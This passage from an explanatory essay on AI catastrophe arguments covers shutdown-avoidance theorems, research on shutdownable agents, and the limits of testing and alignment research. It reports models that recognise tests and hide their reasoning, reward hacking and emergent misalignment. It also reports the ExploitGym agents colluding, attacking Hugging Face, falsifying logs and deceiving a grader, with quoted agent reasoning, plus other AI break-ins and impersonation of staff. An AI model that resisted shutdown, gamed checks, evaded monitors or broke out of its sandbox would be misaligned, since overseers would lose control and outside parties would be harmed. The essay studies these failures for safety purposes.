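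In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. These choices affect only the chance of a press. The agent will make a press less likely if it prefers what happens without one, and more likely if it prefers what happens after one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and has no objection to interfering with the button in itself.

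An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but the second theorem shows that useful agents will usually have one. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, which makes 36 pairs of a short run with a long run. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer within runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. It must then prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run. So it can be indifferent between each long run and at most one short run, and it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. In most situations it will therefore care whether somebody presses the button.

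The third theorem concerns whether an agent would be deterred by the time and effort that interfering with a button usually takes. Suppose an agent would rather discover 5 facts today and 8 tomorrow than 6 today and 5 tomorrow, and would rather discover 6 today and 5 tomorrow than 6 today and then shut down. By transitivity, it prefers 5 and 8 to 6 followed by shutdown, so it would give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. Long tasks require patience, so the time and effort are least likely to deter the agents that companies most want to build.

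Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proofs but doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from them. His dog would like to eat whatever it finds in the street, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running when nobody has objected and prefer to stop once somebody has. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that carrying on would be dangerous. The first theorem assumes that the agent treats interfering with the button as a neutral act, but an agent that cared at all about human wishes would therefore not do so. Thorstad grants that agents will not always do what we want, but this does not show that they would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. In the tests he reviews, some current models carried on with a task despite notice of shutdown, but did so much less often when clearly instructed to allow shutdown.

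Thornley had considered training agents to dislike interfering with the button. He doubts anyone could be confident that this dislike was general and strong enough, because "interference" is a complicated idea and engineers cannot yet predict how their systems will behave. Thornley and Thorstad are worried about different failures. Thorstad is right that modest concern for people would often be enough, and that the theorems do not show such concern to be unlikely. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where that concern is missing, and his reply offers no protection there.

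Thorstad is more persuasive about a theorem on trained agents. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar apply the reshuffling argument of Turner and colleagues to an agent that meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. The agent will probably avoid shutdown if it values the future enough and if every set of rewards that fits its training is equally likely. Thorstad objects that training makes some of these sets more likely than others. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never encountered one. But the model may carry over the wrong lesson from training, as the coin agent did.

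### Agents that do not mind when they stop

Thornley suggests dropping the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes, which decision theorists call completeness. Someone may have no preference between a career as a lawyer and one as a musician. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra £100 a year as a lawyer would make her prefer law. If it wouldn't, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. He proposes agents with such gaps between all runs of different lengths. The fact-finding agent would then prefer 5 facts to 4 only when both runs are the same length. The second theorem assumes completeness, so it would no longer apply.

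Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent chooses as though it could not affect when it will stop. Suppose that if the agent leaves the button alone, a short run worth 1 and a long run worth 5 are equally likely. It could instead interfere, which would raise the chance of a long run to 90 per cent but make a run of either length worth half a point less. An ordinary agent weights each value by its probability. It gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 for leaving the button alone and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.1 for interfering, so it interferes. Thornley's agent ignores the probabilities of the two lengths and adds up the values, which gives 1 + 5 = 6 for leaving the button alone and 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 for interfering. It leaves the button alone, because interfering makes it worse off in a run of either length.

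This would be of little use if nobody could train such an agent. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) use a scoring rule that gives an agent a lower score for repeating the same run length. They first tried it on simple agents that collected coins on a small grid. The agent faces the same small puzzle many times without remembering its earlier attempts. With two lengths available, an agent that chose the long run in its first two attempts has its third score multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long run again and by about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as possible within it.

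Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved on to neural networks and tested them on 200 grids not seen in training. Each grid contained a button that delayed shutdown. The agents collected about three quarters of the coin value available for the run length they chose, which was 11 or 18 per cent better than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm. Their randomness scores were also about 0.75 out of 1, which is what an agent would get by choosing one run length a little under four times in five and the other length the rest of the time. Language models trained the same way came close to the maximum on both measures.

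In a harder test, two small language models could pay to influence when shutdown would happen, a situation they had not met in training. According to Cullen and colleagues, the training cut the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Before training, paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts, and afterwards on at most 1 per cent. This is evidence that the attitude carries over to new situations. However, an agent that fully satisfied Thornley's condition would never pay, and these models still paid roughly a quarter of the time. The tests also used questions about imaginary grids, and Thornley helped run them.

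Thorstad's main objection is that the agent performs worse, a loss he calls a safety tax. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a delay button, and only the longer run lets the agent collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but Thornley's agent presses it half the time, and would do so even if the longer run offered a thousand times as many coins. Cullen and colleagues agree that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning, since it compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for the run length the agent chose.

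Part of this drawback is unavoidable, because the proposal is meant to prevent an agent from extending its own run whenever that would serve its goals. How much it would matter in practice depends on what counts as stopping. If a flat battery counts, a delivery robot would have no reason to spend time recharging. If only the makers' button counts, the robot could look after itself normally, but training would have to teach it to distinguish the button from other ways of stopping. The proposal also leaves out much of what Soares and colleagues asked for. An agent could be indifferent to the length of its run and still deceive people or do harm before anybody pressed the button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with the agent's uncertainty about what people want, which might fill some of these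 gaps.

### Can anyone prove that a system is safe?

Makers who could not rely on an agent's cooperation might try to contain it by checking in advance that nothing it does will harm people. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that strict containment is impossible even in theory. They rely on Turing's proof from the 1930s that the halting problem is unsolvable, which means that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

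The argument connects the two problems by supposing that somebody had a perfect harm-checker, which could decide whether running any given program would ever harm people. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that runs *P* in a sealed simulation, where it can do no damage, and then does something harmful if and only if *P* finishes. By using the harm-checker on the new program, we would learn whether *P* stops. Turing showed that no method can do this for every *P*, so the perfect harm-checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues bring superintelligence into the argument by assuming that it could run any program.

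The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. It does not show that any particular program is impossible to verify. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program which prints one word and then ends will halt. Engineers who need certainty write their software in a restricted style that makes proofs possible. A checker may also answer "don't know", and cautious makers could refuse to run anything it did not approve. This policy would reject many harmless systems, but it is consistent with the theorem. A real computer also has finite memory, which makes its behaviour decidable in principle, although it has far too many possible states to check one by one.

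The practical obstacles are much more serious than the theoretical one. To prove a system harmless, its makers would need an exact definition of harm, a reliable model of the world it acts in, and a program simple enough to reason about. They have none of these for a large neural network connected to the internet. Soares and colleagues point out that even "shut down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping all its machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if it first dismantles what it has built, parts of it must keep running for days. Developers therefore rely mostly on testing, and they can run the most dangerous tests only on systems too weak to cause a disaster.

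## Can trials on weaker systems make stronger ones safe?

Engineers usually make a dangerous technology safe by watching it fail and fixing what went wrong. AI developers can do this with weak systems but, according to the fifth premise, not with one able to kill everyone. This matters less if many of the lessons from weaker systems still hold for the stronger one.

### The first critical try

Suppose a method of making AI safe has a 30 per cent chance of working on a single try. With ten independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent.

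In his essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky says the first critical try could involve a system that can design weapons, one that could break into enough computers to build something cleverer than itself, or one that could manipulate people through any two-way contact with them. Nobody can measure these abilities exactly, so a company might make the critical try without knowing it.

He also sees a deadline, because he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading one gaining that ability. A company therefore can't make everyone safe by building only weak systems, since somebody else will build a strong one. He thinks the problem would be a grave challenge by historical standards even if developers had a deadline but unlimited safe retries, or a single try but unlimited time.

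Work on weaker systems can improve the odds of success on the first critical try, but it cannot provide a second. Suppose that half of the 70 per cent chance of failure comes from faults that show up in weak systems and half from faults that show up only in dangerous ones. Fixing every fault that shows up in weak systems would then raise the chance of success from 30 to 65 per cent, and further work on those systems would not raise it any more.

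With nothing else to go on, Yudkowsky makes a rough guess that deliberate good behavior meant to deceive a system's makers is about the median alignment problem of superintelligence in order of appearance. Around half of the problems would then first appear after it. But language models have already behaved deceptively in experiments while far too weak to kill everyone. On his assumption, many of the later problems could also appear before the critical try.

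### Why safety might not carry over

A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks, so the weaker system's good behavior is poor evidence of what the stronger one would do. Yudkowsky thinks some problems may first arise when a system sees that it could kill and replace its programmers, by which point it would already be dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to building space probes, whose defects often appear only after launch. They argue that expecting methods tested on weak AI to work on superintelligence is like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Kraus warns that such analogies can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. The space analogy is also partly encouraging, because NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, in 1976, succeeded. Its engineers could not rehearse on Mars, but they knew enough physics to predict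 how conditions there would differ. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a system's goals change as it becomes more capable.

Several safeguards can also fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer uses three checks, each of which misses a dangerous system one time in ten. If the misses are independent, all three checks will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if every miss happens because the system detects that it is being tested, all three will fail together one time in ten.

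Researchers can try to produce future problems early, in the lab. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help if they foresaw all the dangerous problems, produced them in advance and found solutions that still worked on the real ones. He doubts they can do all of this. Safety would require all of it, but doing only some could still reduce the risk.

### Systems that recognise a test

Developers want to know how a system behaves outside tests, but a test shows how it behaves while being tested. The difference matters little if the system can't tell when it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI have reported that a model came to recognise tests more often during an experimental training run.

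According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, safety testers found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning that the models write out before answering, but Astra wrote much less of it when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

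Testing can still expose a model that recognises half the tests. Suppose the model misbehaves in one in ten of the tests it mistakes for real work, and never in those it recognises. It will misbehave in 5 per cent of all tests, so a hundred tests will expose it more than 99 per cent of the time. Testing is least reliable, however, for the behaviour that matters most, which is trying to overpower humanity. A developer can fake an ordinary office task convincingly, but a chance to take over is far harder to fake, and a cautious system might hold back unless it was sure the chance was real.

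### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, accepts that there will be only one critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he objects that Yudkowsky often confuses this with a much stronger claim, that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He expects people to learn a lot from them. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures to study, and they have standards, not yet met, for how well they should understand networks.

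He also argues that a system's goals need not survive one drastic leap from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training it as its intelligence gradually rises and correct dangerous tendencies while they are still weak. He compares this to breeding animals. If people had been bred for friendliness, and the smartest of the friendly ones had carefully continued the breeding, he thinks the process might not break down until people were far more capable than they are now.

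Yudkowsky often imagines a system that hides its abilities until it can win. Christiano answers that training constantly rewards impressive results, and so works against any system that holds back. He expects people to see systems do slightly less impressive things before any system can build nanotechnology. His argument works better for hidden abilities than for hidden goals, because a system can hide its goals without lowering its scores.

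Christiano argues that researchers can study deception in advance. If they don't solve it, people die whatever other problems there are, but solving it would let them see those problems and work on them. His argument is sound if they solve deception early enough to have time for the rest.

Christiano thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity, and that the time between weak systems and very strong ones may be short. He also points out that companies can sell valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions to handle, but not much harder to solve scientifically.

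### The last step

Even if progress is gradual, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, an essay written for LessWrong's review of 2022, describes the path to such a system as gradual, predictable improvement followed by a jump to superintelligence, unless someone interrupts it. The hard part would be stopping at systems that can do research on their own but are not yet much more competent than people.

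Upgrading AI in small steps is reassuring only if the last step resembles the earlier ones. Suppose safety methods have held through ten upgrades of equal size. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional formula, gives a chance of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92 per cent, that they will hold through the next. The formula treats all the upgrades as alike, but a system that wanted power and expected to lose a conflict would have behaved as well through the first ten as a safe system would.

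This scenario requires every earlier system with bad goals to be patient. A system that expects its makers to replace it within months may have little to gain by waiting, especially if its successor will have different goals, so it might act even at poor odds. If each of ten successive systems had a 20 per cent chance of acting too soon, people would have an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one failed attempt. Gradual progress makes such warnings more likely because it produces more systems that are dangerous enough to try but too weak to succeed.

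A warning helps only if people respond to it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity is bad at responding to shocks. Kraus replies that their takeover story assumes a world with no meaningful AI regulation, in which nobody suspects an AI even after it starts a plague. He finds this implausible, and the public alarm in 2026 over much smaller incidents supports him.

Sudden progress would leave fewer chances for warnings, but the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that it is coming. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he compares people trying to build AI that sustains its own improvement to chemists, who can make many of the components of life but cannot assemble a living cell. If he is right, people will remain involved at every step and be able to stop and test. But progress can be very fast even when people direct it, and competition discourages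 them from stopping.

### Using AI to do alignment research

Christiano predicted that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models nearly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This suggests that the point Christiano described is close, so researchers can now check his prediction.

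The most direct evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small, openly available model so that it misbehaved less. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents read one another's findings before trying again. They stopped after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stopped rising.

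The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method closed. If a model scored 40 out of 100 before training and 70 afterwards, the method had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the results from three to five tests. A method that closed 60, 50 and 40 per cent of the gaps on three tests would therefore score 49 per cent, while one that closed 90, 90 and 0 per cent would score zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

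For all ten failures, the agents' leading method also reduced bad behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. When agents optimised for only one test, however, the improvement did not carry over to other tests of the same failure. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging, but Chen and colleagues applied each method afresh to the larger model, so the result does not show whether a system's good behaviour survives when that system becomes more capable.

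For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the agents could see their results and try again and the people could not. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. The study does show that agents can try many methods cheaply, since they cost about $4 an hour, while each person was paid $150.

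In another experiment on whether a weaker system can help to align a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on a simulated audit to 65 per cent. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 per cent. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and a superintelligence might be much further ahead of the models used to align it than Opus 4.8 was of Sonnet 5.

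These results support Christiano's prediction for failures that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues warn that agents can't work on a failure that is new or too rare to have a test. Some failures may appear only after a system has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. The team worries that alignment could then improve more slowly than ability, because feedback on ability is easier to get.

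### Is checking easier than doing?

If AI systems produce most of the alignment research, people will have to decide which of it to trust. Christiano expects this to be manageable because, in almost every field of research and development, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 is much harder than checking that 83 and 97 do.

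Yudkowsky and Soares say that people cannot tell good solutions to the alignment problem from bad ones, and that an AI clever enough to find the solutions by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus accepts that current systems make serious mistakes, but thinks near-future ones might be capable enough to have useful ideas and safe enough not to kill anyone.

Some research claims are easier to check than others. If a paper claims that a method makes a model lie less on certain tests, reviewers can run those tests. They can't directly test a claim that the method will keep a superintelligence honest, because nobody can safely create the conditions it describes. They may find a flaw in the argument for it, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

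Even good reviewers can approve mostly bad work if sound proposals are rare. Suppose that 10 proposals in 1,000 would work, and that reviewers judge each proposal correctly 95 per cent of the time. They will approve about 10 good proposals and 50 bad ones, so only 16 per cent of what they approve will work. A second, independent review of the approved proposals would raise this to nearly 80 per cent. But reviewers, like the raters who grade answers in training, often make the same mistakes.

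The agents that Chen and colleagues studied sometimes tried to get around their checks. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved confirmed cheating. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. The study did not report any of the 39 methods as its result. However, the model that confirmed the cheating, Claude Opus 4.8, also powered the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

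### What would slower development buy?

The case for slowing down is that it gives developers more time to learn from each generation of AI before building the next. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he saw little use for the time because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

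According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would use the time to run the companies' operations more carefully, improve alignment, understand what happens inside models, and test them for longer. Suppose each round of testing and repair takes two months and removes half of the faults that tests can reveal. If AI ability doubles every four months, developers get two rounds per doubling and leave a quarter of those faults. If it doubles once a year, they get six rounds and leave less than 2 per cent. More rounds would not remove faults that appear only in dangerous systems. For those, the best hope on Amodei's list is a better understanding of what happens inside a model, which might reveal a bad goal before the model acts on it.

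Amodei's plan has three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. The other two parts matter because of Yudkowsky's deadline. If only the leader slows down, its rivals catch up, and even if all of today's leaders slow down together, better chips and published methods will eventually let others reach the same ability. Amodei still opposes a complete halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

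A developer that accepts even a modest delay risks falling behind its competitors. 80,000 Hours notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection. A slowdown also delays the benefits of AI, including new medicines. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, therefore recommend that the United States prepare now for a possible slowdown through measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

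Anthropic has since taken some steps alone. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, it moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a more capable new model to help develop the next one. Amodei has proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. If a failure takes three days to appear, 14 days allow at most four rounds of finding and fixing failures, and 60 to 90 days allow at most 20 to 30.

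In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says he believes that people can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or why he expects the company to find out in time if it is wrong. He adds that the outside evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

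## What has the behaviour of real systems shown?

Until recently, most of the evidence on unintended goals and resistance came from theory and from small agents in simple games. Researchers have since made language models misaligned on purpose to learn how misalignment arises, and in 2026 agents from several companies broke into computers that nobody had meant them to reach. More reassuringly, developers have reduced some kinds of misconduct by changing how they train their models, and Anthropic rates the risk of a catastrophe from its current models as low.

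### How bad behaviour spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues took language models that had already been through safety training and trained them further on one narrow task, writing code with security flaws. The models also began to give toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a Chinese model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

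Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. In the second case the models still learned to write flawed code, but the flaws helped the user instead of harming them. So the damage seems to have come from what the examples implied about the writer's intentions, not from the flaws themselves.

Other teams have reproduced the effect with different models and data, including bad medical advice, according to the review in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). Even training on harmless data, such as outdated names for birds, can change the identity a model seems to adopt in unrelated answers. One explanation is that training changes a network's whole character more easily than it teaches the network to behave badly only when writing code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for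 exceptions in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

These experiments support the second premise, about unintended goals, because the training taught the models much more than the examples contained. They do not show that ordinary training makes models malicious. Minder and colleagues object that training only on narrow data poorly represents how companies train models, and recommend mixing in harmless examples. Zhang and colleagues found that the resulting misbehaviour appeared much more often on some questions than on others. A developer would also quickly notice an assistant that gave toxic answers to ordinary questions.

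The explanation also gives some reason for hope, because if a model generalises by adopting a character, training on good examples might affect its behaviour as broadly as training on bad ones. Developers would then not have to teach the right behaviour separately for each situation. But *Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets the effect as narrow training wearing away the earlier safety training. If so, the good character was fairly shallow to begin with.

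### When training rewards cheating

Few companies would deliberately train an assistant to sabotage its users' code, but any company might accidentally reward cheating. A model told to make a program pass its tests can sometimes succeed by tampering with the tests, and training will then reinforce the tampering. Earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

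In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat in training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and it also started to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to share its makers' aims.

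The researchers largely prevented this spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated, but it no longer learned to act as a rule-breaker in general. The teaching-material comparison in Betley and colleagues' study worked in much the same way.

This study is closer to real training than the one on insecure code, because it used real tasks and an ordinary fault in the scoring. It was still partly artificial, since the researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it. The remedy is easy to apply and seems to work, which counts against the view that misalignment is too deep for developers to influence. But it does not stop the cheating, and the largest incident of 2026 began with agents that were trying to cheat on a test.

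### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a collection of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended every agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

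The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 records of what the agents did, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

The trouble started because many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent cannot be solved in the required way. Agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some found a place where they could leave messages for one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise in the collection.

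The agents could have submitted those answers and received full marks. But they had read a research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how each agent had obtained its answer. Although OpenAI was not running any such check, hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the grader they expected, and many attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how that grader worked.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. It classified 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' work, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Learning about the grader was the main motive for about 60. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

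By 12 July the agents had reached private database records and private software stored at Hugging Face. Then most of the agents leading the attack stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The agents had also broken into parts of OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI reports that the break-ins continued after the period the investigators studied.

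About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. As far as the investigators know, nobody had built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. The incident is better evidence than the laboratory experiments in this respect, because the misconduct arose from a company's normal work.

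### What the agents wanted, and what they gave up

The incident strongly supports the second premise. Each agent was instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents understood this and discussed it at length, but they pursued a passing score instead.

It also gives some support to the third premise, that systems with different goals will turn to the same means. The agents were working on many different exercises, yet hundreds of them worked together to gain information, wider access to computers and control over the records of their own behaviour. Nobody had told them to seek any of these. Some had been trained to work with other agents, which might explain why they cooperated so readily.

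The agents were, however, willing to risk their own survival. Some of their experiments required an agent to take a risk that would probably ruin its own exercise or end its run, and the agents recruited volunteers. One that had a lot of time left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This fits the theory better than it may seem to, because survival matters only as a means to a goal, and this agent thought it had already spoiled its chances of passing. But a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for a shared project is not obviously safer for people trying to keep control than one whose members won't.

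The agents' knowledge of right and wrong made little difference. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but most of the agents went ahead. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One refused to take part. Another asked the group whether it could use a stolen email account to contact the owner of a dataset, and obeyed when another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation.

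Thorstad's test of GPT-4o showed only that a model can understand morality. The Hugging Face records show that real systems understood morality and acted against it. What they did was much less serious than mass murder, however, and the few cases of restraint suggest that moral training had some effect.

The agents seem to have influenced one another strongly. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. A developer that tested agents one at a time could easily miss this. For example, if one agent in a thousand would start such an attack alone but nine in ten would join one already under way, tests on single agents would show a misconduct rate of 0.1 per cent. A thousand such agents in contact with one another would probably produce an attack by hundreds.

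### Whom were they deceiving?

At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained false entries, all of them small and obvious tests. In their written reasoning, the agents almost always named the automatic grader as the target, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. In the clearest cases, agents attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files they sent to Hugging Face.

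This is the most reassuring part of the investigation, because an AI system that meant to take over would have to hide from people, but it is only moderately strong evidence. If an agent with hostile aims had a 50% chance of mentioning them in its reasoning, finding no mention halves the odds of such aims. The 1,300 records also don't give 1,300 independent chances to find a mention, since nearly all the agents ran on the same model and probably shared any aims it had.

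Wijk and colleagues also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have. They note that more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

No agent reported the attack to a human. The search found between three and six that considered raising an alarm about misconduct, but none did. Some decided it wasn't their task, while others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. This is discouraging for any company that hopes its AI systems will police one another.

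### Missed warnings

OpenAI had warnings before the attack. Agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards since May, and in early July their activity caused a breakdown that led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused several evaluations, wiped the system the agents had used for messages and started again on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had also seen agents using the internet without permission about a month before staff on duty decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

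Kraus had argued against Yudkowsky and Soares that people would notice a dangerous AI and react. People reacted strongly to the attack, but the experts closest to it had seen smaller signs and carried on. This partly supports the fifth premise, because learning from weaker systems requires developers to act on what they observe in those systems.

OpenAI argues in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That may well be true, and it suggests customers were in less danger than the attack implied. But OpenAI also says it ran these models with reduced safeguards, which companies do to measure what a model can do. The most capable new models may therefore have the fewest safeguards when their makers understand them least.

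### Break-ins at other companies

Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built all four tests. Claude was told that it was working in a simulation with no internet connection, but the tests were misconfigured and gave it real internet access.

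These cases are weaker evidence about Claude's goals than the Hugging Face attack is about the goals of OpenAI's agents, because the testers had asked Claude to break into things and had given it false information about where it was. The cases are better evidence about control, since a simple mistake in setting up a test was enough to let a model loose on strangers' computers.

The incidents also show how hard such events are to count. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. At that rate of one incident per 47,000 records, a company whose agents carried out a million similar runs a day would have about 21 incidents daily. The first search missed the fourth case, so Anthropic searched about 481 million records of many kinds. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review,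 and the review found nothing else as serious. The size of the search is reassuring, but it relied on Claude to judge other copies of Claude.

Meta and Google have disclosed similar break-ins during tests of hacking ability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta blamed an attack by its Muse model on a configuration error at a testing firm. In September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google revealed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 in hacking tests the institute ran. Several developers have had the same trouble, so carelessness at one company cannot be the whole explanation.

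Most of these cases have an obvious weakness as evidence of danger, because people had asked the models to practise hacking. In a test in October, nobody had asked them to. The firm Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian report based on earlier coverage, recounts that about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, which owns the collection of problems they had been asked about. They posed as staff and tried more than 200 times to open confidential records. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and went back to the real one.

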